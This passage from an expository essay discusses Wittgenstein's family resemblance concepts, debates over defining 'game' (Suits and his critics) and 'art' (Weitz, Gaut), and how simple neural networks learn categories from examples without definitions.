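# Family resemblance concepts and how neural networks learn categories without definitions

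## Concepts, definitions and family resemblance

The members of a family resemblance concept resemble each other in overlapping ways, but no single feature is both common to all of them and unique to them. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein named the idea in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and his best-known example was the word "game". Psychologists used the idea in the 1970s to explain how people sort things into kinds. It also fits how neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, learn categories from examples.

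Family resemblance raises the practical question of how to teach a person or a machine a word that nobody can define. Most parents could not define "game", but their children still learn the word. The question matters more for machines, because developers want AI systems to be helpful and avoid harm but have no agreed definition of "helpful" or "harm" to give them.

Here, a category is the set of things a word applies to, and a concept is whatever a person or system uses to sort things into that category and reason about them. *Categorization* (Lupyan, 2026) describes this sorting as treating different things as the same. For example, recognizing dogs requires treating a poodle and a mastiff as the same kind of thing.

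### The classical view

For most of the history of philosophy, the standard view was that you teach a word by giving its definition. On this classical view, to have a concept is to know the conditions that every member of the category meets and that nothing else meets in full. The stock example is "bachelor", which Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, split into the conditions of being unmarried, male and adult. Each condition is necessary, because anyone who fails it is not a bachelor, and together they are sufficient, because anyone who meets all three is a bachelor.

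The view that concepts are definitions is appealing partly because a single list of conditions explains several things. You decide whether a man is a bachelor by checking him against the conditions. You learn the word by the reverse process, assembling the concept from simpler ones, as Margolis and Laurence (2003) explain in *Concepts*. The conditions also determine who counts as a bachelor, whether or not anybody has checked.

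Philosophers test a proposed definition by looking for counterexamples, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* gives simple ones. "A four-sided figure" is too broad as a definition of a square, because it includes oblongs. "An unmarried male under 70" is too narrow as a definition of a bachelor, because some bachelors are 80. Adding equal sides and right angles to the definition of a square eliminates all the counterexamples.

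Outside mathematics, concepts are rarely this easy to define. For a long time philosophers defined knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier found counterexamples, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), dozens of papers have since failed to produce a definition that everyone accepts. Margolis and Laurence give a case of this type. Henry turns on the television, sees McEnroe beat Connors in the Wimbledon final, and concludes that McEnroe is this year's champion. The broadcast is a recording of last year's match, but McEnroe has just beaten Connors again in this year's final. Henry's belief is true and he has good reason for it, yet few people would say he knows it. Even defining "bachelor" as an unmarried adult man is a little doubtful, because the Pope fits the definition but it seems odd to call him a bachelor.

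A defender of the classical view can say that people have tacit definitions, which they apply without being able to state. Margolis and Laurence think it more likely that nobody finds the definitions because there are none. They infer this from many failed attempts, so a future success could still count against it. Wittgenstein's challenge is more fundamental, because he doubts that people need a definition to use or explain a word.

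### What Wittgenstein argued

Wittgenstein makes this argument in sections 65 to 71 of the *Investigations*. He has been describing "language-games", small practices in which people use words to get something done, and he imagines a critic complaining that he has never said what they all have in common, or what makes them language. He admits this, but replies that nothing common to them all explains why we call them all "language". He then uses the example of games to show how this is possible.

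Wittgenstein asks the reader to look at board games, card games, ball games and others and see what they share. He tells the reader not to assume that they must have something in common because they share a name: "don't think, but look!" Card games keep some features of board games and lose others. Patience has no competing players, and a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it isn't winning or losing. Chess and tennis take different kinds of skill, and ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but otherwise has little in common with either. All games do share some features, such as being activities, but a definition must also exclude activities that aren't games, such as funerals.

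Wittgenstein compares the similarities between a concept's instances to the likenesses in a family (*Familienähnlichkeiten* in *Philosophische Untersuchungen*). Build, eye colour, gait and temperament appear in different combinations among relatives. He also compares a concept to a thread, which gets its strength from many overlapping fibres although none runs the whole length.

In *Family Resemblances*, the psychologists Rosch and Mervis (1975) illustrate family resemblance with four items: AB, BC, CD and DE. Each letter stands for a feature. Every item shares a feature with at least one other, but no feature appears in all four, and the first and last items, AB and DE, have none in common.

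Each of the four contains B or D, so someone might object that they do have something in common. Wittgenstein anticipates this and replies that calling such an "or" a common feature is only playing with words. One might as well say that something runs through the whole thread, namely the overlapping of the fibres. Another difficulty is that "B or D" also lets in BE. It is unclear whether BE should belong, because it shares a letter with three of the four members, more than any member does with the others.

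The philosopher Ben-Yami discusses the same problem with real words in *Vagueness and Family Resemblance* (2015). War resembles games in having winners and losers, skill and strategy, yet it is not a game. He explains that people introduce "game" and "war" as contrasting words and divide the cases between them. Likewise, BE stays out of the category if it already belongs to a neighbouring one. This seems right, but it means that a learner can't rely only on resemblance to members and also needs to know what the word excludes.

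In section 68 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that nobody has drawn a boundary around "game", and that this never troubled anyone who used the word. He compares this to tennis, which has rules even though none of them covers how high a player may throw the ball. Ben-Yami connects this with what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture: a term can be clear in every familiar case and still be unclear in one that nobody foresaw. When mathematicians invented complex numbers, for example, existing usage did not settle whether these were numbers, so they had to extend the concept.

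How, then, would you explain to someone what a game is? You describe some games and add that these "and similar things" are games. Wittgenstein insists that this is no makeshift, because the person explaining has no better knowledge in reserve. You can draw a sharp boundary for a special purpose, as you can fix one pace at 75 centimetres, but people could measure in paces before anyone did that. Nor does a speaker need to have thought of every exclusion in advance. Suppose you ask me to show the children a game and I teach them to gamble with dice. You may fairly protest that you didn't mean that sort of game, even if dice had never crossed your mind. (A definition of "game" would not have helped, since dice games are games.)

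The logician Gottlob Frege held that a concept must have sharp boundaries, just as an area must have a boundary to count as an area. In section 71 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein replies that if you point to a spot in a city square and tell someone "Stand roughly there", they know what to do even though you have drawn no line. He thinks teaching by example works the same way. The learner has to use the examples in a certain way, and doesn't need to find a common feature in them that the teacher couldn't put into words.

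Wittgenstein's failure to find a feature common to all games does not prove that none exists. He could have missed one, and the philosopher Bernard Suits later proposed one. Ben-Yami's reading makes the argument less vulnerable to this objection. On that reading, Wittgenstein's main point is that we do not call things games *because of* a common feature, so even if one exists, it plays no part in how people use the word. In section 77, Wittgenstein extends the thought to ethics, suggesting that anyone looking for a definition of "good" should ask how we learned the word and from what sort of examples.

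### Three properties that come apart

No feature is common to all games, the category has a blurred boundary, and some games are better examples than others. A category can have any one of these properties without the other two, although they are easy to confuse.

A category can lack a common feature and still have a sharp boundary and no central members. One example is a category defined as exactly four items, AB, BC, CD and DA. No letter appears in all four, but the definition settles what belongs. Each item shares a letter with exactly two others, so none is more central than the rest. Ordinary language has precise lists too. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, gives the phrase "two or four or six", which leaves open which number is meant but has exact conditions for being true.

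A word has a blurred boundary when there are borderline cases, where the reasons for and against applying it do not settle whether it applies. "Dead" is an example. All dead animals share a feature that no living one has, since their lives have ended, and no clear case is a better example of being dead than another. But dying can take a while, and at some point in the process there may be no good answer to whether the animal is dead. Ben-Yami points out that colour words also have blurred boundaries without being family resemblance concepts, because their use is not governed by multiple criteria. They are a less pure example of blurred boundaries than "dead", though, since some reds are better reds than others.

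In arithmetic, some examples of a category can seem better than others even when none are borderline cases. Ben-Yami observes that 4 may strike people as a more typical even number than 17101962, although both are exactly divisible by two.

Ratings of typicality, or how good an example a thing is, therefore cannot show by themselves that a concept lacks a definition. Ben-Yami makes this point against Rosch. He says we can find out whether something is a family resemblance concept by looking at how people explain it. That seems correct about the logic, but it doesn't settle how people mentally sort things, and two of the three properties may have a common source in that mental process.

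The psychologist Hampton (2007) argues for this in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*. Robins and penguins are both certainly birds, yet robins are more typical. Two other psychologists, Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith, had concluded that membership and typicality must come from different mental processes. Hampton replies that this does not follow. Let *x* be how similar a thing is to our idea of a bird, and compare two functions of it:

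- *e*^*x* / (1 + *e*^*x*), which climbs towards 1 and never passes it
- *e*^*x*, which keeps on growing

If membership behaves like a bounded function of *x* and typicality like an unbounded one, a robin and a penguin can both have a membership score of almost 1 and still differ in typicality. Hampton tested a model of this kind on earlier judgments of 482 items in 17 categories. The probability that people judged an item to belong to a category rose with its typicality, roughly along the S-shaped curve that the model predicts.

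Psychologists have two main answers to the question of what an item must be similar to in order to belong to a category. One is a prototype, a summary of what members of the category tend to be like. The other is an exemplar, a remembered individual member, such as the particular metal spoon or wooden spoon in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts*. Either could be the *x* in Hampton's account, and people may well use both.

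### How a neural network learns a category

A neural network consists of many simple, connected units. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection has a number called its weight. To compute its activation, a unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on that connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is a function that turns any sum into a value between 0 and 1.

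A simple example is a network with five input units, one for each letter from A to E, and one output unit that gives the probability that an item belongs to the category. All the weights start at zero, so every sum is zero and the output is 0.5 for every item. The network then receives AB with the label "member", which makes the correct output 1 and the error 0.5. A learning rule changes the weights from A and B by a small amount, say a tenth of the error, in the direction that shrinks the error. Both weights rise to 0.05, and the output for AB rises to 0.525. The output for BC also rises, to 0.512, because BC contains B, even though the network has never received BC. The output for DE stays at 0.5. Training repeats this step many times, with non-members pushing weights down, and no one ever supplies a definition.

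A network this small cannot learn some categories. Suppose AB and DE are members and AD and BE are not. Each pair of items uses the letters A, B, D and E once, so whatever the weights are, the sums for the two members add up to the same total as the sums for the two non-members. No cut-off can therefore have both members above it and both non-members below. Adding a layer of units between input and output solves this problem. One of these units might come to respond when A and B occur together, which no single weight can capture. In larger networks, an item usually produces a pattern of activity over many such units, each of which also helps represent other things. This is known as a distributed representation.

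Any such pattern is a list of numbers, which gives the position of a point in space. With one coordinate per letter, AB is the point (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). It lies about 1.4 units from BC and 2 units from DE, so patterns that resemble each other more are closer together. The average of the four members is a simple prototype, and BC and CD lie closer to it than AB and DE do. BE, which is outside the category, is exactly as close to the average as AB is, so distance from the average can't be used to distinguish them. Language models represent each word or word fragment as a list like this, called an embedding, which often has thousands of numbers, and training moves the points.

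Égré describes how this works for a network that classifies pictures of plants. It trains on labelled images, and its final layer gives each class a score, which a formula converts into a probability. The network usually assigns the most probable class. The old difficulties remain. Two classes can be nearly tied, which is a borderline case. Even the best class can have a very low probability because the plant fits no existing category, which is Waismann's open texture again. And when there are only two classes, somebody has to decide what probability is high enough. Égré notes that this choice depends partly on utility, meaning how bad each kind of error would be. In Wittgenstein's terms, that person is drawing a boundary for a special purpose, and the training examples do not determine where it should go.

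## Game: Wittgenstein's example and the attempts to define it

To show that Wittgenstein was wrong about games, someone has to find a feature that all games share and nothing else has. The philosopher Bernard Suits offered the best-known candidate in *The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978). In his short version, playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

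### Suits's definition

The full definition has three parts, which Thomas Hurka explains in his half of *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas, 2006). First, a player has a goal that you could describe, and reach, without the game. In golf the goal is to get a ball into a hole, and in a sprint it is to cross a line before the other runners. Suits calls this the prelusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, "game". (Winning is a different goal, since nobody can win at golf without playing it.) Second, rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching the goal. A golfer can't carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in, and a 200-metre runner can't cut across the infield. Third, the player accepts these rules just because they make the activity possible.

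The condition about accepting the rules excludes people who use inefficient means because they have no choice. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, since he would rather have the machine. The exact wording of the condition matters too. In 1907 the philosopher Hastings Rashdall approved of defining sport as overcoming difficulties simply for the sake of overcoming them. Hurka imagines a professional golfer who cares only about money. The definition Rashdall approved absurdly implies that this person isn't playing golf. Suits's definition counts him as playing because he accepts the rules in order to play golf, even though he plays golf in order to get paid.

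A game doesn't have to be hard to fit the definition. In rock, paper, scissors, the goal is to show a hand that beats your opponent's. The easy way is to wait and see what your opponent throws, which the rules forbid. The same three conditions cover a children's hand game and an Olympic sprint, which is impressive if games are as varied as Wittgenstein thought.

### Golf, chess and ring-a-ring-a-roses

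Golf fits Suits's definition about as well as any game does. *A critique of Suits's (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein's position on the definability of 'game'* objects that it sounds odd to say a golfer uses a club instead of their hands, or a high-jumper jumps instead of using a ladder, just as it would to say that someone is walking in the park instead of flying to Mars. But an odd remark can still be true, and golfers do sometimes cheat by moving the ball by hand.

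Chess is harder to fit to the definition because its goal, checkmate, can't be explained without explaining some of the rules of chess. A king is in checkmate when it is under attack and no legal move can save it. Angela Schneider and Robert Butcher raised this objection in 1997. The rules of chess do forbid efficient methods, such as moving your opponent's king while they are out of the room, and players accept those rules in order to play.

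Suits replies by distinguishing a particular game of chess from the institution of chess. The institution supplies the vocabulary for describing the goal, but you can bring about the position described without playing a game. *The Rules of the Game*, an excerpt from *The Grasshopper*, illustrates this with a story about Ivan and Abdul, two retired generals who break the rules of every game whenever they can get away with it. In the middle of a chess match, Ivan quickly rearranges the pieces and announces that he has won. Abdul's king really is in checkmate, but Ivan didn't achieve that by playing chess.

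This seems to answer the original objection, although the goal of chess is now less independent of the game than the goal of golf. *Illusory checkmates* (Hickson, 2022) objects instead that before anyone played chess, nobody could know that a checkmate position was achievable. On this view people discovered checkmate by playing, and chess has more in common with mathematics than with darts. Hickson concludes that chess is not a game, though it isn't obvious that you have to know a goal is achievable before you can aim at it. *Chess is Not a Game* (Vossen, 2008) reaches the same conclusion by distinguishing a game from the idea of a game. If Hickson and Vossen are right about what Suits's definition implies, most people would reject the definition rather than deny that chess is a game.

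In ring-a-ring-a-roses, children hold hands, walk in a circle, sing, and fall down at the end. They aren't trying to get to the floor, and it is hard to find any other goal apart from the game itself. If we called being on the floor the goal, and said that the rules forbid the efficient method of sitting down straight away, the same reasoning would make a piano recital a game whose goal is to reach the last note. The children do meet the condition about accepting the rules, because they follow the pattern so that they can do the activity, but anyone who joins a dance meets it too.

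A defender of Suits can reply that ring-a-ring-a-roses is a dance, and that people call it a game only loosely. In response, *A critique of Suits's (alleged) counterexample* cites two dictionaries that call it a "singing game". It also offers catch as a game that arguably has no rules. A parent may tell a child "throw the ball back", but this describes what the players do. Nobody cheats at catch, and nobody needs to appeal to a rule. A reviewer suggested that the name "catch" already contains the rules, which are to throw so that the other person can catch and to try to catch what they throw. The paper replies that these are descriptions made up afterwards for a spontaneous activity.

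Suits thinks that a game without rules would break down, and he uses the chess match to argue this. Abdul responds to the false checkmate by throwing every piece except his king on the floor. Ivan tries to glue the king to the board, Abdul produces a solvent, and they end up fighting. The argument is convincing for chess but less so for two people throwing a ball to each other, because they have nothing to gain by cheating.

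### Forced games, exams and the word "playing"

Ellis (2011) argues in *On the Concept of a Game* that Suits's conditions exclude some games and include things that aren't games, so they are neither necessary nor sufficient. Later philosophers have debated several examples of each problem.

In *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude*, Reiland discusses the television series *Squid Game*, in which people in debt compete at children's games for a huge prize. In one game, Red Light/Green Light, players may move towards a line only when a doll has called "green light". After the game starts, they learn that anyone who loses will be shot. They are plainly playing Red Light/Green Light, but they accept its rules because they don't want to die, not just because the rules make the game possible. Reiland therefore revises the last condition so that *someone*, not necessarily the players, must put the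 rules in force in order to make the activity possible.

Hurka himself later put forward cases where the definition seems to include too much. Suppose you keep to a speed limit of 60 only to avoid a ticket, when driving at 70 would be just as safe. You are accepting a rule that forbids a more efficient way of getting home, but you aren't playing a game. Reiland has a good answer, which is that the authorities impose speed limits to make driving safer, not to make some new activity possible.

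A closed-book physics exam is harder to exclude. The goal is to give correct answers, the rules forbid looking them up, and the teacher imposes those rules so that there can be a closed-book exam. When Hurka asked Suits whether taking an exam was a game, Suits said it was. Reiland agrees, and thinks it doesn't feel like one because exams are always forced, whereas people usually play chess by choice. Taking a practice test for fun does seem like doing a crossword. Still, few people would call an exam a game, and a definition of the word "game" has to fit how people use it.

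Reiland considers tightening the definition by requiring winners and losers, because of another case in which a gunman makes you clean a car with a toothbrush. That isn't a game, but it becomes one if two people have to race to clean their cars and the faster one survives. But this requirement excludes Wittgenstein's example of a child throwing a ball at a wall.

Part of the difficulty is that Suits defined *playing a game* rather than *game*, and chess is a game even while nobody is playing it. Reiland separates three things that "game" can mean: a set of rules with a goal, a single match such as the sixth game between Fischer and Spassky in 1972, and a social practice that can survive a change in its rules, as chess survived the addition of *en passant*. In Suits's definition, the goal and the inefficient means describe the rules of a game, while the attitude describes the people playing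 it or, in Reiland's version, whoever makes them play. So even an excellent account of playing might leave it unclear what the noun applies to.

Hurka accepts a few counterexamples because he thinks a small mismatch with English usage doesn't matter if the definition picks out something unified, philosophically interesting and close to what people mean by "game". This is reasonable, since he wants to use the definition to explain why skill in games is valuable. But it makes the definition much less useful against Wittgenstein, who was talking about the things we actually call games, because a claim about how a word is used can't be refuted by proposing a slightly different use.

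Hurka nevertheless says that Suits proved Wittgenstein wrong, though Suits himself never claimed to have done so. In a passage that Ellis quotes, Hurka says that people who reject theories without first making a serious effort to find one are "simply being lazy, like Wittgenstein himself". Suits was almost as harsh in his preface. Wittgenstein told his readers to look and see, but according to Suits he had already decided that games were indefinable, so "his look was fleeting, and he saw very little". Juul quotes this remark in *Ring a Ring o' Roses as a Game* and finds it a little harsh on a theorist of language rather than of games.

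### Family ties

Another argument that games have something in common is that Wittgenstein looked for the wrong sort of feature. Mandelbaum (1965), in *Family Resemblances and Generalization concerning the Arts*, describes someone who shuffles cards, lays them out in piles and turns them over one by one. When you ask what game they are playing, they say they are telling fortunes. This looks much like patience, but the resemblance doesn't make it a game. Similarly, an angry fight between two boys can look like a wrestling match without being a game.

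Mandelbaum then uses the family comparison to argue against Wittgenstein. The people in three photographs may all have round heads, deep-set eyes and dark curly hair, but you would call this a *family* resemblance only if you thought they were related. Members of a family share an ancestry, which you can't see in their faces. Games may also share a feature that you can't see by watching them or reading their rules. Mandelbaum suggests that it is the purpose for which people invented them, such as to absorb players or spectators for non-practical reasons.

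This suggestion covers forced games, since the inventors of Red Light/Green Light presumably wanted it to be fun. But it also covers things that aren't games. Midgley's *The Game Game* (1974) points out that the features used in two earlier definitions of games, the pleasure they give and their separation from ordinary life, also apply to art, watching television and a miser's delight in gold. Absorbing non-practical interest does too. Mandelbaum claims only that Wittgenstein didn't look everywhere for a common feature. He doesn't claim to have found one, or even that there must be one.

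This charge is a bit unfair, because Wittgenstein did ask whether all games are amusing, and a game's rules don't answer that. *Mandelbaum: Criticism of Anti-Essentialism in Art* replies more generally that Mandelbaum wrongly takes Wittgenstein to mean only properties that things directly exhibit, and so ignores Wittgenstein's distinction between seeing something and seeing it *as* something.

The fortune-teller still shows that resemblance isn't enough. The philosopher Julius Kovesi, whom Midgley quotes, says that if we could extend a word along any similarity, we would end up with a mesh instead of a rope. Football uses a ball, as did the cannons that bombarded cities, and chess takes two people, as does a duel. Suits wondered why nobody calls it a game when a policeman chases a robber, if resemblance makes things games. Ben-Yami's point about war helps here, because we already have other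 words for police work and duels, but it doesn't explain why people drew the line between "game" and those words where they did.

Midgley's own explanation is that games meet human needs, and that these needs have a structure. Games are partly a way of ritualizing conflict, and each ritual has to suit its conflict. You couldn't replace football with lawn tennis, because tennis isn't a team game, involves no physical contact and doesn't get anyone dirty. This is a good account of why games matter to people, but it's hard to turn into a test for whether something is a game. Midgley also argues that metaphors such as Wittgenstein's own "language-game" work only because we know what unites games. That doesn't follow, because a metaphor about games can rely on typical games, just as calling someone "a sort of Borgia" requires only a vivid idea of the worst Borgias.

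In *Against Family Resemblance*, the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that similarity is too common to hold a concept together, since everything is similar to everything else in some respect. Hitting stones with a stick to clear a piece of land is similar to golf, but it isn't a game. McGinn accepts Suits's definition, but thinks Wittgenstein would be wrong even without it, because he overlooked the possibility that "game" is indefinable. In the same way, it's hard to say what straight, curved, squiggly and closed lines have in common except that they are lines, but nobody concludes that "line" is a family resemblance concept.

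McGinn also argues that all family resemblance concepts have something in common, because overlapping similarities connect the members of each one. The concept of a family resemblance concept is therefore not itself a family resemblance concept. This would be a problem for someone who said that all concepts work by family resemblance, but McGinn notes that Wittgenstein didn't say that. In *Family Resemblance*, McGinn also objects that even if games have no definition, families are a bad comparison, because genetics unites families and nothing similar unites games. He thinks musical instruments would have been a better comparison. His point about genetics is the same as Mandelbaum's observation about ancestry, but Mandelbaum uses it to look for a hidden common feature rather than to criticize the metaphor.

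### What a successful definition would refute

If someone repaired Suits's definition until no counterexamples were left, it would refute Wittgenstein's claim in section 66 that games, his best example, have no common feature.

Even a correct definition of "game" wouldn't show that speakers use it, and people talked about games for centuries before Suits published his in 1978. In section 75, Wittgenstein asks whether knowing what a game is amounts to having an unformulated definition, one you would recognize as expressing your knowledge if someone stated it. He thinks not, because the examples you could give already express what you know. Suits's definition doesn't do very well on this recognition test. Philosophers have argued about it for decades, and they test it by asking whether exams and squid games are games, so they must have some way of judging these cases without it.

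A defender of tacit definitions might say that grammar is similar, since people can tell a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule. This is a fair reply. A definition that correctly predicted what people say about unfamiliar cases would be some evidence that they were tacitly using it. However, people might give the same answers by comparing each new case with games they remembered.

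A definition also wouldn't show that examples are a poor way to explain a word. Wittgenstein argues in section 71 that people can misunderstand definitions too. A child who had only heard Suits's definition might well decide that a physics exam is a game, while one who had learned the word from chess, tag and catch probably wouldn't.

Like Ben-Yami, Hommen (2025), in *Family resemblance and the problem of universals*, reads Wittgenstein as making a point about how people use words. On this reading, speakers don't need a definition, and having one isn't enough, because they also have to apply the words in it correctly. If this is what Wittgenstein meant, a good definition of "game" would take away one of his examples but leave most of his argument intact. *A critique of Suits's (alleged) counterexample* similarly defends him by arguing that he objected only to the assumption that every definition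 must state an essence, not to definitions themselves. Sandis (2021), in *Family Games*, also sides with Wittgenstein, but thinks the usual talk of "family resemblance concepts" is problematic for reasons unrelated to Suits's objection. McGinn, in *Family Resemblance and Skeptical Solutions*, allows that a philosopher could doubt that games have an essence without doubting that the word "game" has a meaning.

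### Which concepts are like "game"?

Wittgenstein's other example in this part of the *Investigations* is number. In section 67 he says that we call a new kind of thing a number because it is related, directly or indirectly, to things we have called numbers before. A critic suggests in section 68 that "number" must then mean cardinal number or rational number or real number and so on. Wittgenstein answers that you can use the word with a rigid boundary like this, but you don't have to.

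McGinn finds this example even worse than games, because numbers have plenty in common. You can add, subtract and divide them, they come in different sizes, and mathematicians can construct them all from sets. But these features don't define "number". Complex numbers don't come in sizes the way ordinary numbers do, since no ordering of them fits their arithmetic. You can add, subtract, multiply and divide fractions such as (*x* + 1)/*x*, where *x* is a variable, but nobody calls those numbers. And mathematicians construct nearly everything from sets, including things that aren't numbers.

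Wittgenstein didn't think every mathematical concept was like this. In a passage from *Philosophical Grammar* that Hommen quotes, he calls cardinal number a rigorously circumscribed concept and gives the formula [1, ξ, ξ + 1], which means you start with 1 and add 1 to get each further number. So a family resemblance concept can include narrower concepts that have exact definitions.

The philosopher Renford Bambrough went further in "Universals and Family Resemblances" (1960–61) and applied the idea to all general words. He was trying to settle an old dispute about what justifies calling many things by one name. Realists say that the things share a feature, and nominalists say that it is only a convention. Bambrough's model has five objects and five features:

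| Object | Features |
|---|---|
| e | A, B, C, D |
| d | A, B, C, E |
| c | A, B, D, E |
| b | A, C, D, E |
| a | B, C, D, E |

Each object lacks a different feature, so no feature belongs to all five, and yet it is hardly arbitrary to group them together. (This is a much closer family than Rosch and Mervis's four items, since any two of Bambrough's objects share three features.)

Some words seem to have definitions, such as "brother", which means a male sibling. Bambrough gives two arguments that these words are no exception. The first is that even if all actual instances of a concept share a feature, the name also applies to possible instances without it. As Hommen says, this assumes what it is supposed to prove, because "brother" might apply only to male siblings in every possible case. The second is that you can never finish explaining "brother" by definitions, since you would have to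 define "male" and "sibling", and then the words in those definitions. That is true, but extending the explanation doesn't make "brother" apply to anyone who isn't male.

Bambrough also has to explain why the word "game" doesn't extend to everything that resembles a game. Poker and stock trading both use real money, which Monopoly doesn't, but poker and Monopoly are games and stock trading isn't. His answer is that games do have something in common, namely that they are games. Many readers have found this either trivial or obscure. Hommen defends it by arguing that Wittgenstein thought some similarities were basic. Just as you can see that two people are related without being able to say how they look alike, you can see that poker and Monopoly both have a playful nature. On this reading Wittgenstein was, surprisingly, a kind of essentialist, who believed that people know the essences of things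 but can't put them into words.

Bambrough's formula doesn't seem to help with disputed cases. Midgley imagines applying it to exploitation. If all that cases of exploitation have in common is that they are cases of exploitation, we are no better placed to decide whether the next case is one. McGinn's proposal that "game" is indefinable has the same problem. It may well be true, but it doesn't help someone who is unsure whether to apply the word. Midgley says that for concepts like exploitation, oppression and justice, we may use several different marks, but we have to assume that they are connected.

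Philosophers disagree about whether "good" is a family resemblance concept. Long before Wittgenstein, Aristotle noticed that honour, practical wisdom and pleasure seem to be good in different ways, though it can't be mere chance that we use one word for them. Kuusela's *Wittgenstein and the unity of good* considers whether the word spreads by analogy, as "deep" spreads from a deep sea to someone deep in thought. G. H. von Wright objected that "good" doesn't seem to have a primary sense for the others to extend.

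In section 77 Wittgenstein compares defining a blurred concept to drawing a sharp copy of a blurred picture. Several sharp rectangles could match a blurred red rectangle, but if the colours run into each other without any outline, you might as well draw a circle or a heart. He says that people who look for definitions in ethics and aesthetics are in this position, and that "good" must have a family of meanings. Von Wright and Peter Hacker nevertheless argue that Wittgenstein didn't regard "good" as a family resemblance concept, or shouldn't have, while James Klagge argues that he did. They disagree partly about whether "good" behaves like "game" or "art", for example whether people can extend it to new kinds of cases. Kuusela agrees with Klagge, but because of remarks Wittgenstein made elsewhere. He reads section 77 as methodological advice that someone who keeps failing to define a word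 should check whether people learn it in several different practices before assuming that it needs a better definition.

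## Art: whether a cluster of criteria is still a definition

Three years after the *Philosophical Investigations* came out, Weitz (1956) argued in *The Role of Theory in Aesthetics* that "art" is a word like "game", so philosophers who look for a feature that all works of art share will not find one. Clive Bell and Roger Fry had defined art as "significant form", meaning combinations of line and colour that move us in a special way, and Tolstoy had defined it as the expression of emotion. Weitz replied that Bell and Fry leave out what a picture depicts, and that we often call something art without finding any emotion in it. He also rejected his own earlier theory, that a work of art is a whole made of interacting parts, because it fits many things in nature too.

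### Weitz's argument from novelty

Weitz thinks nobody could ever define art, because artists keep making new kinds of it. Suppose a new book has characters and dialogue, like earlier novels, but has no regular time sequence and includes real newspaper reports. Weitz thinks critics decide whether it is a novel rather than discover it. They compare it with the books they already call novels, and then either extend the word to cover it or invent a new one. Weitz calls a concept open if a case like this could come up. He thinks the only closed concepts are those of logic and mathematics and those that people close on purpose, such as "extant Greek tragedy".

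Weitz's argument has several weaknesses. The philosopher George Dickie pointed out that a general concept can be closed while the concepts under it are open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* gives the example that biologists keep finding new kinds of dragonfly without changing what "insect" means. Longworth and Scarantino (2010), in *The Disjunctive Theory of Art*, add that if all artists were after novelty, a definition of art could mention it. Not all of them are, since prehistoric artists seem to have followed established models. A long run of failed definitions is evidence that art has no definition, but it doesn't show that one is logically impossible, which is what Weitz claimed.

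Weitz also describes how people recognise art, and this part of his paper has lasted better. We usually call something art when it has most of a bundle of properties, such as having been made by somebody, with skill and imagination, in a medium that others can perceive. Weitz says that none of these properties is necessary, not even having been made by somebody, because we can say "This piece of driftwood is a lovely piece of sculpture." Dickie would say that this extends the word to things that merely look like art, which seems right. Weitz also says that no collection of these properties is sufficient, but his best-known successor disagrees.

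### Gaut's cluster account

In 2000 the philosopher Berys Gaut proposed that art is a cluster concept. Ito (2010), in *選言的定義としての芸術クラスター理論の妥当性について*, traces the idea to section 79 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where Wittgenstein asks what we mean by "Moses". We might mean the man who did all or much of what the Bible says Moses did, but we haven't decided how much of that could turn out false before we would say Moses never existed. John Searle later built a theory of names on this passage, and Gaut applied the same structure to art.

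Gaut lists ten criteria that count towards something's being art. As Longworth and Scarantino set out his account, he makes four claims about them:

- Anything that meets all ten is art.
- Some smaller combinations are also enough, although it is partly unclear which.
- No single criterion is necessary.
- Anything that meets none of them is not art.

He allows one exception to the third claim: every work of art is the product of an action, which rules out the driftwood. He defends the rest of the claim with examples. Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* isn't beautiful, Aesop's fables don't convey complex meanings, and the first works in a new art form don't belong to an established one.

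The table applies Gaut's criteria to Duccio's altarpiece the *Maestà* (1308–11), to *Fountain* (1917), a urinal that Marcel Duchamp submitted to an exhibition, and to a well-made chair that a carpenter designed for sitting. Some of the entries are debatable.

| Criterion | *Maestà* | *Fountain* | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Beautiful or otherwise aesthetically pleasing | yes | no | yes |
| 2. Expresses emotion | yes | no | no |
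| 3. Intellectually challenging | no | yes | no |
| 4. Formally complex and coherent | yes | no | yes |
| 5. Can convey complex meanings | yes | yes | no |
| 6. Shows an individual point of view | yes | yes | yes |
| 7. Original | yes | yes | yes |
| 8. Product of great skill | yes | no | yes |
| 9. Belongs to an established art form | yes | no | no |
| 10. Product of an intention to make art | unclear | yes | no |

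The painting is an easy case because it meets at least eight of the criteria. The tenth is in doubt only because a fourteenth-century painter may not have had our idea of art. The urinal is harder. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that its white curves, though you could admire them, are irrelevant to identifying the artwork, since Duchamp deliberately chose an object that he thought had no aesthetic qualities.

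*Fountain* and the chair each meet five of the ten criteria. Most philosophers of art accept *Fountain* as art, while most people would call the chair furniture, so no rule requiring a minimum number of criteria can include *Fountain* and exclude the chair. An original philosophy paper can also meet five (criteria 3 to 7) without being art. Gaut saw this problem and, according to Fokt's *The Cluster Account of Art* (2014), rejects both counting the criteria and weighting them. He proposes instead to examine each combination and ask whether something that met it would be art.

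Gaut might prefer to call the chair a borderline case. Monseré (2013), in *Disentangling Borderline Cases of Art*, calls his account a prominent example of using such cases to test theories of art, but she doesn't think they are a valid test. The account gives little guidance on the chair, at least, because if you are unsure whether such a chair is art, you will be just as unsure whether the combination of criteria it meets is enough.

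### The reduction to a long "or"

Stephen Davies and Robert Stecker both objected that Gaut had offered a definition of art while denying that there is one. If someone finished Gaut's inspection and listed every combination of features that is enough to make something art, the result would have the form "a thing is art if and only if it has A and B, or B and C, or C and D", and so on. Every work of art would meet this condition and nothing else would, so it would be necessary and sufficient even though no single feature in it is necessary.

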